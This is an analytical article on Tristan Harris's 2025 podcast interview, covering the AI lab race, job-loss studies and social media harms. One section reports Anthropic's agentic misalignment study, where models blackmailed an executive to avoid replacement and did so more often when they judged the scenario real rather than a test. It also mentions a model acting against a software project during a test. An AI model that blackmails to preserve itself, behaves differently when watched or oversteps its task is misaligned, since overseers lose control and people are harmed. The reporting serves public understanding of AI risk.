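# Tristan Harris on The Diary of a CEO: AI incentives and the race between labs

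## What was the episode, and how was it received?

On 27 November 2025 the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* released an episode titled "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes! We Need To Start Protesting!" In the episode, which runs for two hours and 23 minutes, the host, British entrepreneur and investor Steven Bartlett, spoke with Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, an organisation concerned with how digital products affect their users. Harris argued that the companies building artificial intelligence are in a race, that the rewards for winning push them towards an outcome most people would reject if they saw it clearly, and that public pressure and agreements between states could still change the course.

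### Harris, Bartlett and the show

Harris came to AI from social media, as he explains early in the interview. The Singju Post published a full transcript, *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), but it often puts one man's words under the other's name, so the speaker has to be inferred from context. After training as a computer scientist, Harris founded Apture, a start-up whose widget let readers of news sites look up background without leaving the page. He thought he was helping people understand the news, but the publishers who used the widget cared only about whether it kept readers on the site longer.

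After Google bought Apture, Harris joined the Gmail team, where an engineer casually asked why they didn't make the phone buzz for every email. In 2013 he wrote a slide deck of 130-odd pages arguing that Google had a moral responsibility for how it shaped people's attention, and sent it to about 50 friends for comments. The next day more than 130 people had it open at once, and later that day about 500 did. Google kept him on as a "design ethicist".

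*The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about the harms of social media, made Harris known to a much wider audience. He co-founded the Center for Humane Technology with the designer Aza Raskin. *Can We Still Make Humane Technology?*, from Utopias with Dr. Ramesh Srinivasan, credits Raskin with inventing the infinite scroll. The two turned to AI in a 2023 talk, *The AI Dilemma*, in which they described the algorithms that pick the next video or post as humanity's first contact with AI. Harris told Bartlett that he had not thought AI was worth worrying about until two or three years before the interview.

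In the podcast listing for The Diary Of A CEO, Bartlett introduces himself as a university dropout who built a social media marketing company at 18 and later launched an investment fund. His show began in September 2017. By February 2026 it had reached 799 episodes, according to a copy of its Wikipedia article, which also gives the YouTube channel 12.1 million subscribers and 850 million views as of July 2025. The subscriber and view counts cover the whole channel and date from four months before the interview, so they don't measure how many people watched Harris.

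### The argument

Harris uses "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for an AI that can do all the mental work people get paid for, including marketing, illustration, video and code. He says that the leading companies are pursuing AGI and that chatbots are a sideline. He thinks AGI differs in kind from earlier inventions because it would speed up every field that depends on thinking, whereas a discovery in rocketry does nothing for medicine. He says the people racing to build it believe that whoever has it first could own the world economy.

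Nearly everything else Harris says depends on his incentive argument. He predicts what a technology will do to society mainly from what its makers are rewarded for, and gives much less weight to what they intend. He quotes Charlie Munger, the late business partner of the investor Warren Buffett: "show me the incentive and I will show you the outcome". If a company earns money from attention, a lonely or furious user who keeps scrolling counts as a success by the company's own measure, so the product gradually creates more such users even though nobody wanted that. Harris says he saw this coming in 2013. With AI, the reward is reaching AGI first. He expects the companies to accept higher energy prices, lost jobs and sloppy security because these seem minor compared with losing the race to a rival with worse values.

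Harris told Bartlett "There is no arguing with that", but his reasoning from incentives is open to a little argument. An incentive indicates which way a firm will move, but not how far or when. Firms also respond to several incentives, and lawsuits, regulation and the loss of good staff can deter them. Harris more or less concedes this, because many of his own remedies work by adding deterrents of that sort. His method therefore gives a decent reason to expect a certain kind of trouble, but a poor basis for predicting the year it will happen.

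The show's notes for the episode, The Diary Of CEO's *AI Expert* (2025), list its topics in order, though the conversation wanders. Harris gets to AGI about 13 minutes in. He then spends some 25 minutes on the people building it, covering what they say in private, why Elon Musk went from warning about AI to racing to build it, and whether Sam Altman of OpenAI cares about humanity. At around 39 minutes he describes tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement, and argues from them that China's leaders should not want uncontrollable AI any more than America's do. Humanoid robots and jobs take up most of the next half hour.

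That part ends with a discussion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Bartlett suggests taxing the AI companies to pay for it. Harris doubts that would happen, because workers the economy no longer needs would have lost the leverage to demand it. He points out that factory workers in the Industrial Revolution could form unions and win concessions because the factories needed them.

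The second half of the interview turns to AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants. It covers the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, and "AI psychosis", a loose name for delusions that long conversations with a chatbot seem to feed. Harris also talks about the safety researchers who keep leaving AI companies. In the last 40 minutes, the two men discuss what could be done and agree that change will probably require protest.

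### Two years, or ten

The episode's title mentions only two years, but Harris gives a wider range in the conversation. When Bartlett asks whether AGI is coming, Harris says yes, adds that nobody knows how long it will take, and says most people in the industry expect it within "two and ten years at the latest".

According to The Diary Of A CEO's notes, the episode explains how AI could trigger "a global collapse by 2027 if left unchecked" and how it will take 99% of jobs by 2030. Neither forecast is in the transcript. Harris talks about disrupting a billion jobs without a plan for the people who hold them, but he doesn't give a year. The 2027 date looks like the near end of the industry's range, two years from November 2025, with a collapse added.

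The business magazine *Fortune* then repeated the date in *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027* (Angelo, 2026), an article on the interview published on 10 February 2026. The full headline adds "if left unchecked" and attributes the warning to a "former Google ethicist". The wording is so close to the show's notes that they are the likely source. Readers who know Harris only from that headline will judge him at the end of 2027 on a prediction he did not make in the interview.

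### The jobs claim

Harris discusses jobs using two analogies and a number. In one analogy, which he credits to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, AI is a flood of "digital immigrants" with Nobel Prize-level abilities who will work at superhuman speed for less than the minimum wage. Harris says that anyone worried about immigrants taking jobs should worry far more about AI.

The other analogy is "NAFTA 2.0", after the North American Free Trade Agreement of the 1990s. Americans heard that moving manufacturing abroad would make everyone better off. They got cheap goods, but the middle class lost well-paid work and populism surged in democracies. Harris argues that AI comes with the same promise and will do to office work what trade did to factory work. His history is imprecise, because NAFTA covered the United States, Canada and Mexico but not China, which he puts at the centre of the story.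 His point about who gains and who loses doesn't depend on that detail. Both analogies concern what a far more capable AI would do, so today's employment figures are weak evidence for or against them.

Asked whether he expects immense job losses, Harris says "absolutely" and cites a Stanford study of payroll data that found "a 13% job loss" among young college-level workers in jobs exposed to AI. He means the first version, from August 2025, of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). They used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, covering millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms. They sorted occupations by exposure to generative AI, with software developers and customer service staff near the top and nursing aides near the bottom, and tracked employment in each group by age.

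A raw comparison could mislead. If exposed young people worked at firms that were shrinking for other reasons, such as higher interest rates, their job losses would be wrongly attributed to AI. The researchers therefore controlled for whatever was happening at each firm in each period, which in effect compares exposed and less exposed workers under the same employer. With that control, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to that of their peers in the least exposed ones. The actual number of young people in highly exposed jobs fell about 6% between late 2022 and July 2025, ADP Research reported.

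Harris quoted the figure correctly but described it wrongly. It measures a gap between two groups, although he presented it as a count of jobs lost. The researchers also selected workers by age and did not limit the sample to graduates. Two weeks before the episode came out, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had published an update with data up to September 2025, which put the relative decline at 16%, higher than the figure Harris gave.

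They revised the paper again in August 2026. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which summarizes that revision, puts the shortfall at 19%. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there are now 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would be if the group had kept pace. This measure is simpler than the one behind Harris's 13%, and it gives a gap of 15% for July 2025. The gap has therefore widened by four points in about a year, rather than the six suggested by comparing 19% with Harris's figure.

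The revision supports Harris's claim about the direction of the effect but weakens his claim about its scale. The gap is still growing, and it appears in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where they use it mostly to assist with the work. But the first of the paper's six findings is that there is no widespread displacement across the economy, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall among young workers comes mainly from employers hiring fewer of them, so "job loss" is misleading even for them.

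Brynjolfsson and colleagues are also more careful about causes than most people who quote them, and call their results descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it appeared before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring, as the 13% estimate did, still point in the same direction but now depend more on how the calculation is done. Angelo wrote in *Fortune* that the study showed AI "causing" the decline, a claim the researchers do not make.

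The best evidence on the other side is *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, a September discussion paper by Fairlie and Wu (2026). They used the US government's monthly household survey to look at unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Graduate unemployment always jumps in summer, so they compared those months with the four previous summers, and compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who have no degree. They found no spike and no statistically significant rise against either group, even when they included people who want a job but have stopped looking or not yet started. They did find some sign that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

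These results can both be true. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes a post in a hospital office is missing from the payroll figures for exposed occupations but is not unemployed. A household survey also includes fairly few recent graduates, which makes a modest rise in unemployment hard to detect. The question isn't settled. Fairlie and Wu cite four recent studies that find sizeable declines linked to AI exposure and four that find limited effects or favour other explanations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) now updates its payroll figures every month. The evidence so far supports the claim that young people are finding it harder to get into certain occupations and that AI is a plausible part of the reason. Harris's statement to Bartlett that AI is already automating "a lot of the jobs" goes well beyond this evidence.

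### Reception

Bartlett was responsible for part of the episode's reach. Near the end, Harris asked viewers to send the video to the ten most powerful people they know. Bartlett then announced that each viewer could get a personal link that counted how many people they got to watch, and that whoever spread the video fastest would receive merchandise. This was an odd end to a two-hour discussion of what happens when products reward attention. Harris's focus on incentives also applies to the show, since a podcast with sponsors does better with "two years" in its title than with "two to ten".

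Bartlett also disclosed to Harris that he invests in AI because he believes in its benefits, and said this leaves him in a "weird state of contradiction". If his investments bias him, they should bias him against Harris, but he showed little sign of that. He mostly agreed with Harris's main claims, though he raised some real objections, including that decades of warnings about global warming had not changed what countries do.

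The *Fortune* article is the most prominent press coverage, and it treats the interview as a story about work. It is sympathetic but not very exact. Angelo attributes the phrase "digital immigrants" to Harris without crediting Harari. He also reports Harris as predicting that the AI build-out could "hinder growth" unless there is a political backlash. In the conversation, Harris makes that remark after Bartlett asks how the world might turn to a different path, and the progress he says is in doubt is political progress towards that path.

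The short post *Tristan Harris Interview on AI Safety by Steven Bartlett* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, says there is "probably nothing new" in the interview for people who know the subject. It still recommends the interview for friends, family and policymakers as an excellent account of the risk of human extinction and the need for international regulation. The post argues that Harris would persuade them because his record on social media has earned the public's trust and because he knows the people who run AI companies. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, since several of the most striking private remarks in the interview reached Harris or Bartlett through a friend.

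Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, is one of Harris's harsher critics and has attacked his films and funding. Her criticism does not address this episode, so it is more relevant to how far to trust Harris as a campaigner than to what he told Bartlett.

Harris has continued to make his case. In September 2026 he discussed a "race to recklessness" on Fox News Radio's *Extra* (2026), after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of knowingly gambling with human lives. Bartlett has also returned to the subject with later guests, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who share much of Harris's worry, and the writer Ed Zitron, who thinks the industry has oversold its technology. Harris and Bartlett raise no such doubt in their interview, where they assume AGI will arrive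 and argue only about what happens next.

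## Why does Harris think AI companies cannot stop racing?

When Bartlett asks about Sam Altman, Harris answers that on some level the heads of AI companies all care about humanity. But he argues that going faster looks like the responsible choice to each of them, and that together their choices produce a race most people would reject.

### The prize and the fear of a worse winner

In The Singju Post's transcript of the interview, Harris begins with how much the winner would gain. He compares AGI to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*. An AI that could plan a military campaign, undercut competitors, trade shares and break into computers better than anyone else's would give its owner economic, scientific and military advantages at the same time.

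Harris then explains why a small lead might grow. At present, people do AI research by reading papers, thinking of an improvement, writing the code and running an experiment to see whether the model gets better. If an AI could do all that, a company could run 100 million copies of it, and they would build a better AI that did the next round of research faster. This is recursive self-improvement, and people in the industry call its rapid form "fast takeoff". Harris thinks the companies are really competing for this, and that this is why they work so hard on programming ability. He points out that nuclear weapons don't invent better nuclear weapons. His co-founder Aza Raskin makes the same comparison in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, and adds that whoever achieves recursive self-improvement first "theoretically gets a runaway lead".

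The last step in Harris's argument is that each AI builder fears losing to a rival with worse values. Builders believe they would then live permanently in a future shaped by that rival, which makes the harms of racing look small by comparison.

Harris presents all this as what the builders believe, and says their beliefs matter whether or not his listeners share them. That makes his argument easier to defend, because people will race for a prize that doesn't exist if they are sure it does. Some builders also think the prize is close. Fortune noted in its article on the interview that Amodei and Musk have both predicted human-level AI could arrive as early as 2026. But the argument could weaken if the builders' beliefs changed. If a lead in AI lasted only a few months before rivals caught up, coming first would be worth far less and would justify fewer sacrifices.

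### Labs founded for safety

Harris says that, ironically, each new company that was supposed to be the safe one made everyone go faster. In his telling, Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they didn't trust Google with AI, after Musk heard Google's co-founder Larry Page say that it would be fine if a "digital God" took over. Dario Amodei, who worked on safety at OpenAI, later decided that OpenAI wasn't careful enough either and left to start Anthropic.

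The order of events doesn't prove that, since Google might have moved just as quickly without competition. But Harris and Bartlett both treat the release of ChatGPT as the start of the race, and the company that released it was founded for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but argues that a careful company at the front does enough good to outweigh this, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies take much more interest in the practice after a few such messages. This mechanism is plausible, and it creates a real incentive that runs against the ones Harris describes. However, the evidence for its strength is Amodei's recollection, and nobody has measured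 it against the acceleration he admits to.

Harris uses Musk as an example of how a belief in inevitability spreads. Musk used to call AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons and, according to Harris, supposedly spent his only meeting with President Obama arguing for regulation. After ChatGPT came out, Musk concluded that the race was on and he had to join. Harris says that the belief "co-creates the inevitability". Each person who joins for this reason gives the next a stronger reason to join, and investors who think AGI is inevitable supply the money that makes it more likely.

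### Would extinction count as losing?

Most races have an outcome that all the competitors fear. The United States and the Soviet Union could negotiate because both wanted to avoid nuclear war. Harris suspects that some AI builders lack such a shared fear, and he describes how one of these builders might see three possible outcomes.

In the best scenario Harris describes, the AI is controllable and aligned, meaning that it does what its builder wants and doesn't destroy humanity. The builder becomes "God and emperor of the world". In the next, the AI is aligned but beyond anyone's control. It runs human affairs tolerably well, which Harris says the builder would consider "not that bad". In the last, the AI is neither aligned nor controllable and kills everyone. Even then, Harris says, the builder can think of himself as having created humanity's successor, and he needn't feel guilty if he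 believes someone was bound to build it.

Harris supports this claim about what a few people think with things he has heard. A friend of his interviewed senior people at AI companies and reported that, when pressed, they appeal to determinism and say that digital life will and should replace biological life. Harris also says that an unnamed co-founder of one of the most powerful companies said he would "clearly accelerate" if there were a 20% chance that everyone dies and an 80% chance of utopia. Bartlett replies that he has heard almost the same thing from a friend who had spoken to the founder of "maybe the biggest AI company in the world".

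Bartlett and Harris may be repeating the same conversation, so Bartlett's story may not be independent confirmation. Neither man names the speaker, so nobody can ask him whether he was describing his plans or answering a dinner-table hypothetical. At most, stories like these show that someone near the top of the industry holds this attitude, but not how common it is or whether it has changed any decision.

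Statements by named executives are easier to check. Bartlett says that AI leaders talk about abundance in public and keep their fears private, which is unfair to some of them. On the World Economic Forum's podcast, Amodei followed his hopes for curing cancer with a warning of "immense and grave risks". In his November essay, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. Still, the co-founder accepts a large risk that Amodei says is avoidable.

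### A worked example

That difference affects whether the racers could ever agree to slow down. A small example, which is not Harris's and uses invented numbers, shows why.

Suppose two labs can each race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If either lab races, there is also a 20% chance of a catastrophe, which replaces these payoffs with −10 for both. A lab that races while its rival slows down therefore has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−10) = 1.2. The table gives one lab's expected payoff in each case, along with the payoff for a builder who counts the catastrophe as 0 because he would at least have created humanity's successor.

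| The lab's choice | Rival slows, catastrophe = −10 | Rival races, catastrophe = −10 | Rival slows, catastrophe = 0 | Rival races, catastrophe = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | −1.2 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Race | 1.2 | −0.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

With the catastrophe at −10, each lab does best by doing whatever its rival does. It should slow down if it expects the other to slow down (3 against 1.2) and race if it expects the other to race (−0.4 against −1.2). Neither lab wants the race, but mistrust can lead them into it. A lab does better to slow down if it thinks the chance that its rival will slow down is above about 31%. The outcome then depends on whether the labs trust each other and can verify what the other is doing.

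If catastrophe has a payoff of 0, a lab does better by racing whether its rival holds back (3.2 against 3) or races (1.6 against 0.8). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting even though both would gain from cooperating. Both labs race and get 1.6 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Reassuring a lab that its rival will hold back no longer helps, and only an enforceable penalty for racing would change its choice.

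Ordinary optimism would be enough to keep builders racing, even without the ego and quasi-religious feeling that Harris discusses at length. If catastrophe is still scored at −10 but the lab puts its probability below about 7%, racing becomes the better choice in every case. An executive who sincerely thinks his company can make the danger very small will therefore behave much like one who doesn't mind extinction.

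Some insiders doubt that everyone is racing reluctantly. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that he strongly rejects the picture of AI as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone wishes they could slow down. If he is right, Harris's hope that clarity alone will stop the race is too optimistic.

### The blackmail experiment

Another of Harris's arguments for slowing down is that the winner, American or Chinese, might not control what it built. His main evidence is the blackmail experiment.

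Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in 2025, describes the experiment. Each model played "Alex", an AI agent that read and sent email at a fictional company and had been instructed to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was moving towards a more global outlook, and that an executive called Kyle planned to replace Alex that day with a system that shared the new outlook. They also revealed that Kyle was having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models and counted how often the model tried to use the affair as leverage.

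| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | about 0% |

Harris told Bartlett that all the leading models did this between 79% and 96% of the time. That is the range in a chart of five popular models near the top of Anthropic's write-up. Across all 16 models, rates range from about 0 to 96%, and seven models fall below 79%. Harris was right about Claude and DeepSeek. He also tentatively thought that xAI's model had reached 96%, but its rate was 80%.

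Harris also left out the instruction to serve American interests, and described a model that finds out it is about to be replaced. Anthropic tested that version separately, with no assigned goal and a replacement that shared the old model's priorities. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle 86% of the time, but Grok's rate fell to 51% and GPT-4.1's to about zero. No model blackmailed him when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals.

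Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the *AI Panic* writer, objects that the researchers heavily engineered the scenario. Anthropic's own account supports her objection. The team repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. The emails they wrote suggested that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody could reach the board in time, so blackmail looked like the only way for Alex to protect its goal. Because the team built the scenario to produce blackmail, the 96% rate doesn't show how often an AI agent would try it in an ordinary office.

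Anthropic says it was looking for situations that bring out harmful behaviour so that it could give early warning, and that it knew of no such case in real use. The artificial setting also doesn't invalidate the result. No one told the models to blackmail anybody, and most of the other companies' models did it at high rates even though the researchers had tuned the prompts on Claude. Explicit instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage only cut Claude Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%. The artificial setting may even have lowered the rates. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 6.5% of the runs where it decided that it was, and in 55.1% of those where it decided the situation was real.

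Harris's word for current AI, "uncontrollable", is too strong for models that behaved well in the control condition and responded in part to instructions. The experiment supports the weaker claim that training in 2025 did not reliably keep models from doing harm under pressure. More recent evidence is less artificial. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reported that an Anthropic model had acted against a real software project during a test.

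### The race in 2026

Recursive self-improvement was mostly a forecast when Harris described it. A year later there are measurements, mainly from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, for which a small team spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. The estimate of the speed-up is highly uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and dropped to 1.4 when the team included models from other labs.

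Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that 80% is too high. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so when they become more productive, their company has good reason to buy more of it. The extra experiments account for part of the faster progress, and he estimates that AI's own share is under half. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the same assessment as a sign that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR rates the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models as low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

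On either estimate of AI's share, AI is now helping to build better AI, as Harris said it would. But a doubling of speed at one company has not yet given it a runaway lead. Amodei writes that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models; StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the full passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. It may be too early to tell whether such a lead will emerge, since much of the acceleration is recent and the other companies may be speeding up as well.

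According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. This fits Harris's account particularly well because competition led even a company that invites outside scrutiny of its risks to keep the key evidence from the public.

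The calls to slow down are harder to reconcile with Harris's account. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. Harris had told Bartlett that the industry says one thing in private and another in public, but by the autumn of 2026 its best-known leaders were saying in public that the pace was too fast.

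Harris could still be right about the incentives. People who want to slow down but don't trust one another to do it would behave this way, asking a government to bind them all at once. Their request does count against his suggestion that the builders are content to gamble, at least for most of them, though a company gives up very little by calling for a slowdown if nobody else acts.

AI companies that act together to slow down take a legal risk. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that the companies could hold safety talks, whereas Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Whatever its outcome, the suit adds to the pressure to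 keep racing, because antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to agree to compete less.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is the clearest evidence against a strict reading of Harris's claim that competition forces everyone to take every shortcut, because a company that could not risk losing any ground would not have waited.

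The delay is also very small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's view that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Harris mostly had to support this fear of a worse winner with anonymous stories, but Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, gives it under his own name as a reason not to stop.

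## How far does the comparison with social media hold?

Harris's precedent for what AI companies will do to their users is social media, and he thinks he predicted its effects correctly. "Literally everything that we said was going to happen happened," he told the podcaster Sam Harris in April 2026, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026).

In the Bartlett interview, Harris calls the recommendation feed a "baby AI", a narrow AI built only to predict which video or post will keep each user scrolling, and he blames it for addiction, loneliness and polarisation. He says chatbots turn the race for attention into a race for attachment. People can scroll through several apps in an evening, but someone who has told one chatbot about their life has a reason to stay with it, because it can tailor its answers to them. Its maker therefore gains when users confide more in it and less in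 rival chatbots or other people.

### What feeds did to their users

A feed of this kind ranks posts by the estimated chance that a user will watch, like or reply to them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose with those the same users would have seen in date order. The algorithm showed more angry posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked. This is good evidence for the mechanism Harris describes, but he goes much further and says feeds were enough to "wreck and break democracy" and create the most anxious and depressed generation of our lifetime.

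The best-known case for the claim about anxiety is *The Anxious Generation* (2024) by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whom Harris cites with approval. Haidt argues that smartphones and social media replaced play and face-to-face friendship between about 2010 and 2015, and that this caused the rise in teenage anxiety and depression in several countries, especially among girls. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature*, replied that hundreds of researchers have looked for effects that large and have found no effects, small effects or mixed results. She also thinks the causation may partly run the other way, since teenagers who are already struggling may use social media more, or differently.

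Experiments can separate the two directions. Before the 2020 US election, researchers paid about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users to stay off the platform, some for six weeks and others for only one. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) reports that staying off Facebook for six weeks rather than one improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations. The improvement for Instagram was 0.04. An effect of 0.06 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

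The effect is real but very small. It doesn't refute Haidt, because the participants were adults and much of his argument concerns whole peer groups. A girl who quits Instagram alone still has friends who are on it, and an experiment on scattered individuals can't show what would happen if a whole group quit together. It also can't show that the harm is as large as Harris says.

Harris has since also blamed autoplaying video for a fall in test scores around the world. In a second April interview, published by The Singju Post (2026), he told the podcaster Chris Williamson that this is "very, very clear". It isn't clear, because pandemic school closures are an obvious alternative explanation for much of the recent fall.

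### Did feeds break democracy?

In another part of the 2020 research, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues switched some participants on Facebook and Instagram to a feed in date order for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms, which supports Harris's view of what the algorithm is for. But the researchers found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge.

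The researchers may have compared the date-order feed with an unusually mild version of the ordinary one. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that, as an emergency measure, Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to show less untrustworthy news.

More recent experiments on X do find political effects. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that moved hostile partisan posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. People who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party about two points more favourably on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated it less favourably by a similar amount. The researchers compare two points to roughly three years of change in such feelings in the United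 States.

Switching an algorithm off may do little, and *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests why. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 users to a feed with or without the algorithm for seven weeks. People who moved to the algorithmic feed shifted towards conservative positions on some issues, but people who moved off it did not shift back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Polarisation, measured as dislike of the other party, didn't change significantly in either direction.

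So feeds can change what people think and how they feel about opponents, by modest amounts over a few weeks. These effects might add up over fifteen years, or people might adjust. Anyone who says social media "broke democracy" needs much more evidence than that, and also has to explain why countries with the same apps diverged. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, found that over four decades dislike between parties had risen in six of 12 wealthy democracies, most in the United States, and fallen in the other six.

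The Daily Beast's opinion piece *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) treats Harris's whole record on social media as hysteria that he has now transferred to AI. That is too harsh. He was right about what the companies were optimising for and the kind of content this would favour, although he overstates how much damage can be traced to it.

### Courts and age limits

Harris told Bartlett to imagine a multitrillion-dollar lawsuit, like those against the tobacco companies, that forced social media companies to redesign their products. He noted that about 40 state attorneys general had already sued Meta. The cases have since gone further than many people expected.

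In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms, and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming a young woman, as Huamani and Ortutay reported in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The damages came to $6 million, which will barely affect the companies' balance sheets, but thousands of similar suits are pending, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026). The day before the verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from predators. Meta responded to the Los Angeles verdict by saying that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media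 harms trial* (2026). It appealed in July, the Associated Press reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

The attorneys general settled in August, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to resolve the claims of 47 states. The settlement ended a trial in Oakland before Mark Zuckerberg could testify, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Under the proposed terms, Meta will put a hard cap on children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours and limit features such as "like" counts. Harris had asked for design changes of this sort. The payment is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue, far below his figure of trillions of dollars.

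The cases are limited as evidence of harm, because the Los Angeles jury decided what happened to one person and a settlement does not determine cause. But they do provide evidence about incentives. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in Oakland that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this damaged their well-being.

Harris also mentioned Australia, whose ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025, two weeks after the episode. In January the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is roughly two for every Australian aged 10 to 16, so many must have been spare or disused. The platforms did act, but the figure doesn't measure how many children got back on or whether those who stayed off feel any better.

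### Who confides in a chatbot?

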